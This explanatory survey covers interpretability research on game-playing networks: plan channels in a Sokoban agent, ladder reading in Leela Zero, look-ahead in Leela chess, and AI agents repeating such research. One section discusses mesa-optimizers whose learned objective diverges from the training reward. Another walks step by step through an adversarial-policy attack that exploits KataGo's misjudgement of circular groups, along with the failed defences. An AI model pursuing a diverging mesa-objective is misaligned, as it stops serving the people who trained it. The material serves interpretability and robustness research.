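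They tested whether the network used these representations on 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. To force the long route, they added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the first long-route move to the activations at the fork. Doing this at the third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push the box along the long route in 80.6%. With directions from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

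The plan representations also emerged in training alongside the network's ability to solve extra levels when given time to think. Across snapshots from the first 50 million steps, the network solved more of these extra levels when the probes could read its plan more accurately.

These interventions show that the plan guides the moves. The evidence for search is weaker because it comes from interpreting sequences of arrows, and an arrow that appears and then vanishes might have been a poor first guess. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes, which never showed two plans at once.

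### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the released network and found that it stores its plan directly in individual channels, so probes weren't needed to read it. For example, a "box right" channel has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. The team inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

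| Group | Channels | What a strong activation means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's very next move, marked at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The very next move, spread over the whole board |
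| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Some store their values a square or two away from the square they describe, and some mark a planned push with a strongly negative value, so the team corrected for both before interpreting the channels.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the period from ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Until the agent makes the first push, the second stays in a long-term channel. A strong value for the first push suppresses the short-term channel for the second. After the first push, that value disappears and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

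The plan then passes through the groups of channels in order. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so the agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square. They also compute the agent's path to the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, the pooled-next-action channels copy it across the board, and the final perceptron reads it.

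To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' memory at each step by setting their stored values to zero, so the network had to recompute them from the current picture and the other channels. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are 59 path channels, they also tried random sets of 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

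Taufeeque and colleagues also rewrote channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked in 99.7% of attempts on the pooled-next-action channels, which mostly confirms that the last step works as described. It worked in 86.3% of attempts on the box-movement channels, against 82.5% for a probe of box movement. The margins of error on those two figures overlap, so the box-movement channels, though simpler than the probe, are not clearly better at controlling the network. For agent movement, the channels did clearly better, with 53.2% against 20.7% for the probe. The researchers think that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

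### How the network builds a route

Because each channel has a meaning, researchers can read the connections between channels as rules. The weights connecting one channel to another form a kernel, here a 3 by 3 grid that sets how much each square in the first channel adds to the same square and its neighbours in the second. Taufeeque and colleagues found four kinds of step.

Planning starts with the kernels that read the picture, which activate a few squares next to each object. In the "box right" channel, they mark squares to the right of a box, where the box would go if pushed right, and squares to the left of a target, where a box pushed right onto the target would have to come from.

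**Extending.** Suppose $R(x,y)$ is the value of "box right" at column $x$ and row $y$, counting rows from the top, and $D(x,y)$ is the value of "box down". In idealised form, one application of the kernels adds to $R(x,y)$ the amount

$$w\,[R(x-1,y)+R(x+1,y)] + u\,[D(x,y-1)+D(x+1,y)].$$

The term $R(x-1,y)$ extends a route forward, because a box pushed right from the square on the left arrives at $(x,y)$ and can be pushed right again. The term $R(x+1,y)$ extends a route backward from a target. The two $D$ terms let a route turn a corner. The weight $w$ is larger than $u$, so routes go straight until something stops them. The network was not given the game's rules, but its kernels have learned one part of them, which is where a box ends up after each push.

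Walls, targets and other objects contribute negative values, which keep routes from running through them. The extension kernels spread negative values as readily as positive ones, so if a route runs into a wall, the negative value at the blocked end travels back along the route and erases the last part. An alternative route can then grow.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20 by 20 level. A chain growing backward from the target reached a fork and went straight, since the straight kernels are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from there and weakened the chain at the fork. The other branch then grew and met the chain coming from the box. When the team forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall. In a test over 512 levels, making the negative neighbour positive stopped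 a fading part of a plan from disappearing in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the choice between routes.

To choose a direction for a square, the network uses short-term channels for different directions that inhibit each other and reinforce themselves. The strongest channel grows and the others go to zero, a pattern known as winner-takes-all. Long-term channels are not involved, so the network can keep a plan for later without suppressing it.

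### One box and two equal routes

In one test level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally short. Ticks are numbered 0 to 2 within each step of the game.

1. At step 0, tick 1, the picture-reading kernels have already marked the beginnings and ends of both routes. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" have nearly the same value.
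2. Over the following ticks, the straight kernels lengthen both routes from both ends, and the turn kernels fill in the corners. Growth stops at the target and at obstacles.
3. At step 1, tick 2, "down" wins on the box's square and "right" is suppressed there.
4. By step 2, tick 1, the extension is finished, and the plan has settled on going down and then right.

Nothing about the level favours down. The tie breaks because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do. A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how this small bias can settle the choice. Both directions start at 0.5. At each tick, "down" is multiplied by 1.5 and "right" by 1.4, and half of the other direction's previous value is subtracted from each. The values for "down" are 0.50, 0.50, 0.53, 0.60, 0.76, and those for "right" are 0.50, 0.45, 0.38, 0.27, 0.08.

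When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is much better evidence of search than the probes gave, because it shows that the network represents two complete routes for the same box at once and uses those kernels to select one.

Short routes usually win because each application of a kernel adds only about one square, so they connect first. The network does not compare lengths. To show this, the team started the network with two partly built routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. With three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

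### Larger boards and other training runs

The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its final perceptron accepts no other size. To test the network on larger boards, the researchers replaced the perceptron with a small readout of the next move. In the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, the altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It failed on so many because activations in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares none remain to extend it.

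The remedy was to multiply the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before, and a 40 by 40 version of the backtracking level. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor for the 40 by 40 board as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, unable to backtrack. Kernels that are too strong are also harmful because the network must be able to erase routes to prune them.

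The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movement in each, compared with 38 in the original, and all four had extension kernels in both directions. Most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The original network had this pattern after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

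Taufeeque and colleagues call their explanation partial. They found no meaning for 21 channels. They can't explain how the network decides to leave one box half-way, move another and come back, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The clean extension pattern is an average over many kernels, and most individual kernels are shifted or have an extra square or two. The team tested the steps of the algorithm separately, which is weaker evidence than writing the whole algorithm as a program and finding that it makes the same moves as the network.

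### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called a mesa-objective.

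They worry that the mesa-objective may match the training reward during training but diverge from it later. In their example, a network earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors would reveal which. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it.

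Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, which would show that such systems exist. The search half of the claim holds up well, since the network generates routes, drops the blocked ones and chooses among the rest. How it weighs plans for several boxes against each other remains unexplained.

The claim about an objective is harder to defend. The team interprets the path channels' activations as a learned value function, because targets add positive values to a route, obstacles add negative ones, and the network chooses the strongest route. But the activations measure how well a route has connected so far, plus a built-in bias between directions. They do not record the route's length, although the reward penalises every step. The network also outputs an explicit estimate of future reward, but that estimate seems to come from counting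 the squares in the finished plan, and the 2024 study found no sign that it helps choose between plans.

Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, because it explores nearer squares first. The network could therefore be searching even though it doesn't compare lengths. But a breadth-first program has a specific line that checks whether the goal has been reached, while the network's preference for boxes on targets is spread across the kernels that start routes at targets and stop them there.

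Whether the network has a mesa-objective therefore depends on which of Hubinger and colleagues' descriptions one uses. They also describe the mesa-objective more loosely, as whatever criterion the system uses to select between outputs. The network has a mesa-objective in this sense, and it differs from the reward because the network prefers routes that connect early over short ones. If the objective must be explicitly represented, the evidence so far is not enough to show that the network has one.

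### Whether the goal can be swapped

The question matters for an AI safety plan that Wentworth (2022) calls "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find an AI system's search process and its internal concept of what people want it to pursue, then make that concept the target of the search. This would remove any gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective, because people would set the mesa-objective directly. The plan assumes that the system has a suitable concept and a general search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth adds that someone would still have to choose the right goal, and that he would not trust the method on a superintelligent system.

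Researchers can find the Sokoban network's learned search and change the route it chooses, but they have had little success changing its goal. The closest attempt is in the 2024 study, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next and used it to steer the network. The network followed the change in 4.6% of cases on average, and in 13.2% when they counted a case as a success if any of the alternatives worked. Steering with the box-direction probe worked in 43.7% and 77.8% of cases by the same measures.

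Other results suggest that the network keeps returning to its own goal. Steering could not make it push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target. In an almost empty level, the team forced the network to follow a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, it recomputed its route and took a simpler one.

The reason may be that every layer receives the picture of the board at every tick, so the targets' positions keep arriving from outside and there is no single place to overwrite them. Moving a target inside the network would also achieve no more than moving it in the picture, which the network already handles because every level puts the targets somewhere else. Changing the goal itself, for example to keeping boxes away from targets, would mean changing the weights that start and stop routes. The maze-solving network described earlier came a little closer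 to having a swappable goal, because raising one activation could often send its mouse to a chosen point.

This network provides partial evidence on a disagreement in the comments under Wentworth's post. One commenter argues that efficient search relies on heuristics for choosing which plans to consider, and that these heuristics fit one goal, so changing only the goal would leave the system searching in the wrong places. Another says that the chess engine Stockfish's knowledge of winning positions would be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal, such as straight-line distance in any maze.

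In the Sokoban network, Wentworth's description fits the extension kernels, which encode how boxes move and would work for any destination. The commenters' objection fits the network's avoidance of dead ends, because whether a push makes the puzzle unsolvable depends on where the targets are. If the goal changed, the extension kernels would still work, but the avoidance of dead ends would be wrong.

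### AI agents repeat the research

In October 2026, Du and Chung (2026) used findings about this kind of network to test AI systems as researchers. Their paper, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, examined how well agents do without a score to measure their progress. They used Station, an environment in which several agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, and read each other's papers. One task asked the same question as Bush and colleagues, whether a model-free agent forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. Chung is an author of both papers.

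Each run had six agents, three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5. They received the question, the game and a trained network, but not the original paper's findings. They had no internet access or human help. Du and Chung had divided the findings into 11 parts beforehand, four on what probes can read, four on how plans form and change, and three on interventions. GPT-5.5 graded the final reports, and a human expert who graded them without seeing its marks largely agreed.

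Over three runs, the Station agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (75.8%). Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent hands out work to others, recovered 6.1%, and versions of the AI Scientist-v2 system recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. According to Du and Chung, these systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which harmed the later stages. The Station agents were good at finding what the network represents but worse at using it to change the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

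Part of the success came from two rules that kept the agents focused. One agent acted as supervisor and held the others to their proposed directions, and all of them had to stop periodically to ask whether their work mattered. After one such pause, an agent that had been studying how the network tracks walls and corridors applied the same method to the boxes, where the planning is. Without the two rules, recovery fell to 57.9%.

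The models may have seen the findings in training, which could have raised the score. Bush and colleagues' paper was public in April 2025, a year before the companies released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AI Scientist-v2 runs used the same three models and recovered far less. The research proposals also showed poor judgement. One of the original paper's authors rated the 24 that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 for dwelling on minor details.

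## An open copy of AlphaGo Zero reading ladders

Unlike the Sokoban network, AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to bring its move probabilities closer to the results of a tree search, which makes it a natural place to look for a search inside a network. DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks, so researchers study copies that Go enthusiasts trained from the published descriptions.

The most faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero is Leela Zero, an open-source project that ended in 2021. (Leela Chess Zero is a different network.) *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studies its largest version, which has 47 million parameters, about 36 times as many as the Sokoban network. The Leela Zero network has 40 blocks, each with two convolutions and 256 channels. Its input is 18 grids showing where each player's stones stood over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It outputs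 a score for each of the 361 points on the board, a score for passing, and an estimate of who will win.

Du wanted to know whether the network predicts the result of the tree search by searching internally. KataGo, a stronger open-source program, was less suitable for this question. Its developer, David Wu, gave it hand-written inputs, including one that marks stones the opponent can catch in a ladder, the tactic Du chose to study. Leela Zero receives only the stones, so it has to work out ladders itself.

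### Ladders and ladder breakers

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group comes off the board when the opponent fills its last liberty.

In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The defender has to add another stone, and the pattern repeats. The stones run diagonally across the board like a staircase until they reach the edge, where the defender can't gain new liberties and loses the group.

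A ladder fails if there is a ladder breaker, which in the simplest case is one of the defender's own stones in the ladder's path. When the fleeing group reaches that stone, it gains liberties and escapes, and the attacker's stones are left badly placed. The attacker therefore has to check for a breaker before starting, and the breaker may be on the other side of the board.

People usually check a ladder by following it in their heads. This look-ahead involves almost no search, because each side has only one sensible move at each step. Even so, ladders are difficult for Go programs, which can misread them even with thousands of simulations per move, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Leela Zero could not read ladders at all in its early years, but the version Du studied could read simple ones.

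### Fifty pairs of boards

Du made 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder on each. The two boards in a pair were the same except that one had a breaker. The attacker was to move, and Du measured the probability that the network gave to continuing the ladder. On average it was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are averages of log-probabilities, −0.925 and −3.375, converted back to percentages.)

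To find where this difference comes from, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured what share of the log-probability difference each patch accounted for.

Before patching, Du checked how the network stores information. Each block adds its result to the channels it receives, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. Information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point and in the same channel. A version of the logit lens also worked. By layer 10 (counting each block as a layer, starting from 0), the highest-scoring points were already close to the network's final choices, but the full set of scores did not resemble the final output until after layer 30.

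Passing has no point of its own on the board, and the network stores information about it along the top edge. But the weights also let activity in the third row from the bottom add to the score for passing. Du also predicted from the weights alone that the network would be more likely to pass on a board whose best moves lay in that row than on the same board rotated, even though rotating the board makes no difference in Go. The probability of passing was indeed two to three times as high.

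Ladder reading is spread over much of the network. Du patched one channel at a time through all layers and found that 104 of the 256 channels each carried less than 1% of the difference, leaving about 150 that mattered at least a little. Finding a full circuit would mean choosing from 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. Du decided against building one because it would take a lot of work to find and be too large to understand.

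### One channel in the first five layers

The early layers were much simpler. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 accounted for 79.9% of the difference. Given the averages above, that lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, accounted for 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 changes 1,805 numbers, one for each point of the board in each of the five layers.

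The signal for whether the ladder works also appears about as early as the architecture allows. Each layer has two 3 by 3 convolutions, and each convolution moves information by at most one square, so a stone's influence spreads at most two squares per layer. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker's influence needs at least four layers to reach the point where the attacker would continue the ladder. By layer 4, the activations in channel 118 differ sharply between that board and the matching board without a breaker.

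How the network computes channel 118 is much less clear. Du traced its inputs and found 154 layer-channel pairs in layers 0 to 3 that seemed important. Together they recovered only 31.5% of the difference, or about 40% of what channel 118 carries. Du also did not find out how the network recognises the start of a ladder.

The network also has to learn ladders in each direction separately, because its design does not treat rotated boards as equivalent. Du studied ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left.

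Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, found a similar channel for each of the other three directions, also early in the network and with a large effect.

### Heuristic or look-ahead

Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally, partly because its reading of the ladder is complete by layer 4. In addition, a few channels that appeared to play the ladder out had no causal role in the network's choice. Without that causal test, pictures of those channels would have been persuasive evidence of look-ahead.

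The network predicts the ladder's outcome too early to have simulated it move by move. A ladder advances one square diagonally for every four stones, so it takes about 32 moves to reach a breaker eight squares away, but layers 0 to 4 contain only ten convolutions.

But this does not rule out a more compact kind of look-ahead. The Sokoban network's kernels extend a planned route by about one square each time they are applied, which is as fast as a 3 by 3 kernel can carry information. If Leela Zero extended an imagined ladder this way, it would also determine the outcome as early as possible.

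Better evidence for Du's conclusion is that channel 118 does not depend on there being a ladder. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. If the channel tracked the ladder's future moves, its activations should have changed too. Channel 118 may only detect a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network would then have to compute whether that stone matters.

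The network's mistakes are also consistent with it using a heuristic. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. Du attributes the errors on longer ladders to their rarity in the training games, since players almost never play a ladder out. A procedure that followed the ladder step by step should depend much less on the ladder's starting length.

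Du's experiments cover only simple ladders with a single stone as the breaker, and breakers in real games can be far more complicated. Ladders are also a poor test for search, because they offer no alternatives to compare. Leela Zero could use a shortcut for ladders and still compare continuations in a fight where both sides have several reasonable moves, which the experiments do not test.

In a comment under Du's post, David Wu noted that players had already found positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. Wu took this as another sign that such networks learn many heuristics that almost always work, rather than a general method for counting liberties.

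### Circular groups in KataGo

The clearest example of such a heuristic failing comes from KataGo. In July 2026 it lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but only after giving him a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Yet a much weaker program can beat KataGo without a head start.

Wang and colleagues trained that program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary self-play uses the program's own network for both players. Training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

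The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million simulations per move. But the adversary loses to amateurs.

In a typical game it does the following:

1. It plays weak moves and lets KataGo build a large lead.
2. It leaves a small, apparently lost group in one part of the board, and KataGo's stones close around it in a ring.
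3. Over a hundred moves or more, it surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It captures the ring, and with it wins the game.

KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that a beginner might find, but it estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. Its estimate often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. One team member, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

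Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information along a group from point to point without detecting when it has gone all the way round a ring, so it counts the same liberties several times. In the comments on Du's post, Wu suggested looking at eyes instead. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and the opponent can never capture a group with two of them. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe, whatever surrounds them. Counting one eye twice would make the network very confident that the group is safe, whereas the value of extra liberties depends on the rest of the position.

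### Where the misjudgement arises

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In each pair, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone a single square. The change hardly affected the score and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

They also compared versions of the network from before and after Wu began training it on ring positions. The activations hardly differed up to about layer 11 but differed markedly from around layer 21. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared a complete ring with a broken one in a single version of the network. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing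 unusual.

This is much later than the point where Leela Zero determines whether a ladder works, although both networks have 40 blocks and 256 channels. The comparison is loose because KataGo has extra components that pool information from the whole board.

The evidence is also weaker than Du's, because the researchers only read the activations and did not patch them. They say the channels at layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since differences appear in earlier layers. Patching those channels from a broken ring into a complete one would test whether they cause the misjudgement.

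### Attempts to fix it

Beginning in December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. Within six months the original adversary almost never won. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutions with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutions pass information between neighbouring points. New attackers beat every version.

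| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer in place of convolutions | 78% | 65,536 |

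The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations. But all the attacks in the table still relied on rings, with small changes to their size, position or contents. These changes are hardly noticeable to people and would not affect a general method of judging whether a group is safe. The network seems to learn particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

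The transformer failed too, so convolutions are probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a network plays only opponents that share its blind spots. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Mixing the two designs looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), put attention layers between convolutional ones so information could cross the board in a single step. Accuracy at recognising ladders in human games rose from 59.15% to 80.01%, and the success rate of the ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured the attack on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their network, the test that the earlier defences failed. They also trained these networks on human games instead of self-play.

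In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring size, liberties and eyes to cover with examples.

### Other attempts to explain Go networks

Most other work on Go networks describes what they represent or how their outputs depend on the stones, without recovering an algorithm. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), for example, breaks KataGo's estimate of who is winning into interactions, which are effects that appear only when a particular set of stones is present. For ten chosen stones, 80% to 85% of the possible interactions had almost no effect. This gives a shorter description of the estimate, but it does not show which layers produce it or whether the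 computation involves future moves.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes earlier work that used activations in Go networks to predict which Go terms a commentator would mention. As with any probe, this does not show that the network uses those concepts to choose its moves.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to trace a circuit in a Go network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, still cites Du's work as the example from Go. Recent papers more often use KataGo as a measuring tool. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for instance, uses KataGo's estimates of which player controls each point. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo's developers have released stronger networks based on transformers, so the findings about layers 21 to 26 describe an older design.

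## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Du's ladder experiments could not show whether a large game-playing network looks ahead when it has real choices. Chess tactics are a better test. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. The project later replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that the new design added more than 100 Elo points and led to tournament wins over Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine.

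Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer version of Leela with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) and 109 million parameters, more than twice as many as Leela Zero. They left out the tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single forward pass.

### Where a future move could be stored

Each of the 64 squares is a token, and each layer has 24 attention heads. For any board position, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. After the last layer, the network computes a move's score from the activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers likewise store information about future moves on the squares involved.

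This section counts each player's turn as a half-move, although chess players usually count a turn by White and a turn by Black as one move. The first move is the one Leela has to choose, the reply is the opponent's move, and the follow-up is Leela's next move, the third half-move.

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move seems to lose a piece unless the player sees the checkmate that follows. If Leela looks ahead here, its activations for the h4 square should contain information about the rook move before the network selects the knight move.

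### Hard puzzles and small changes

The 22,500 puzzles come from the chess site Lichess, which lists the best line for each one. Jenner and colleagues chose them with the help of a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

- The weaker network gives none of the player's moves in the line more than 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is easy to predict.

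Patching also required an altered board for each puzzle. The team generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the correct move fell below 10% while the weaker network's log-odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that gave the player a much better position, because Leela might abandon the old move for a new opportunity, such as an undefended queen. Of the remaining candidates, they used the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

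This procedure removes changes that obviously spoil the move, such as a new enemy pawn guarding the landing square. In the knight example, the altered square is h6.

### The square of the follow-up move

Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the knight example, the square that matters most changes with depth. In early layers it is h6, where the boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate. Both boards have the same contents at h4, so any difference in its activations must come from other squares. In late layers the most important square is g6, because the network computes the knight move's score from there.

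The same pattern holds on average over the whole set. At layer 10, overwriting the follow-up's landing square lowers the log-odds of the right move by 1.88. A move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13,$$

so its probability would fall to 13%. A move that started at 90% would fall to 58%.

For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is strict because choosing the largest of 61 effects favors the other squares.

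The reply's landing square has no comparable effect, even when it differs from the first move's. This may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because losing information about the opponent's best defence would not lower the network's evaluation of the first move. The squares that pieces leave also have little effect, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why.

### Heads that connect the two moves

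Information stored on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that copies information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first move.

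They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so an effect this large from one of them is good evidence that the connection matters. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so Leela must also have other ways to find the right move.

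The attention head L12H12 carries information backward, from a later move to an earlier one. Other heads seem to work out what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the way a knight moves, 27 that follow the bishop and 29 that follow the rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three half-moves, they blocked information flowing out of the follow-up move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. They kept that square's connection to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still represent the move itself.

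In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking the information from a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence that Leela computes something about a future position, because its choice of move depends on information that travels from a square the piece has not yet reached, along the lines the piece would move on from there.

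The probe for the follow-up has the same form as an attention head. It scores each square $y$ by comparing its activations $h_y$ with those at the first move's landing square $t_1$, and turns the scores into probabilities for the follow-up's landing square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_z e^{s_z}},\qquad s_y=(Uh_y)\cdot(Vh_{t_1}).$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. The probe's accuracy peaks at 92% after layer 12. A second probe of the same kind predicts which square the piece comes from. The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, the right follow-up would depend on which one they played, and no probe could predict it reliably.

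The mechanism also depends on the kind of tactic. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The averages therefore mostly describe sacrifices. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 did less than cutting all its others.

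### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for one move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 because the reply lands on the same square as the first move and the follow-up lands elsewhere. The network relies on different attention heads for different patterns.

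| Pattern | What happens | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, and the follow-up lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three half-moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The follow-up lands on the reply's square | No single head |
| 123 | All three land on different squares | No single head |

Cruz then looked further ahead. In most kinds of puzzle with five half-moves, patching the landing square of the fifth affected the choice of the first. The effect was strongest in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by moving to the same square, and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. The probe's accuracy fell with distance, and at the seventh half-move it was low but still higher than on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh half-move, which is the player's fourth move, is close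 to the limit of how far ahead Leela can look.

L12H12 also connects the fifth half-move to the first. Its behaviour seems to depend on the pattern of landing squares rather than on how far ahead the move is. This favours a general mechanism that applies at several depths, because a network that had memorised separate rules for each depth would not need to use the same head. But the head matters much more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in other lines. So Leela seems to have several specialised routines that share some parts.

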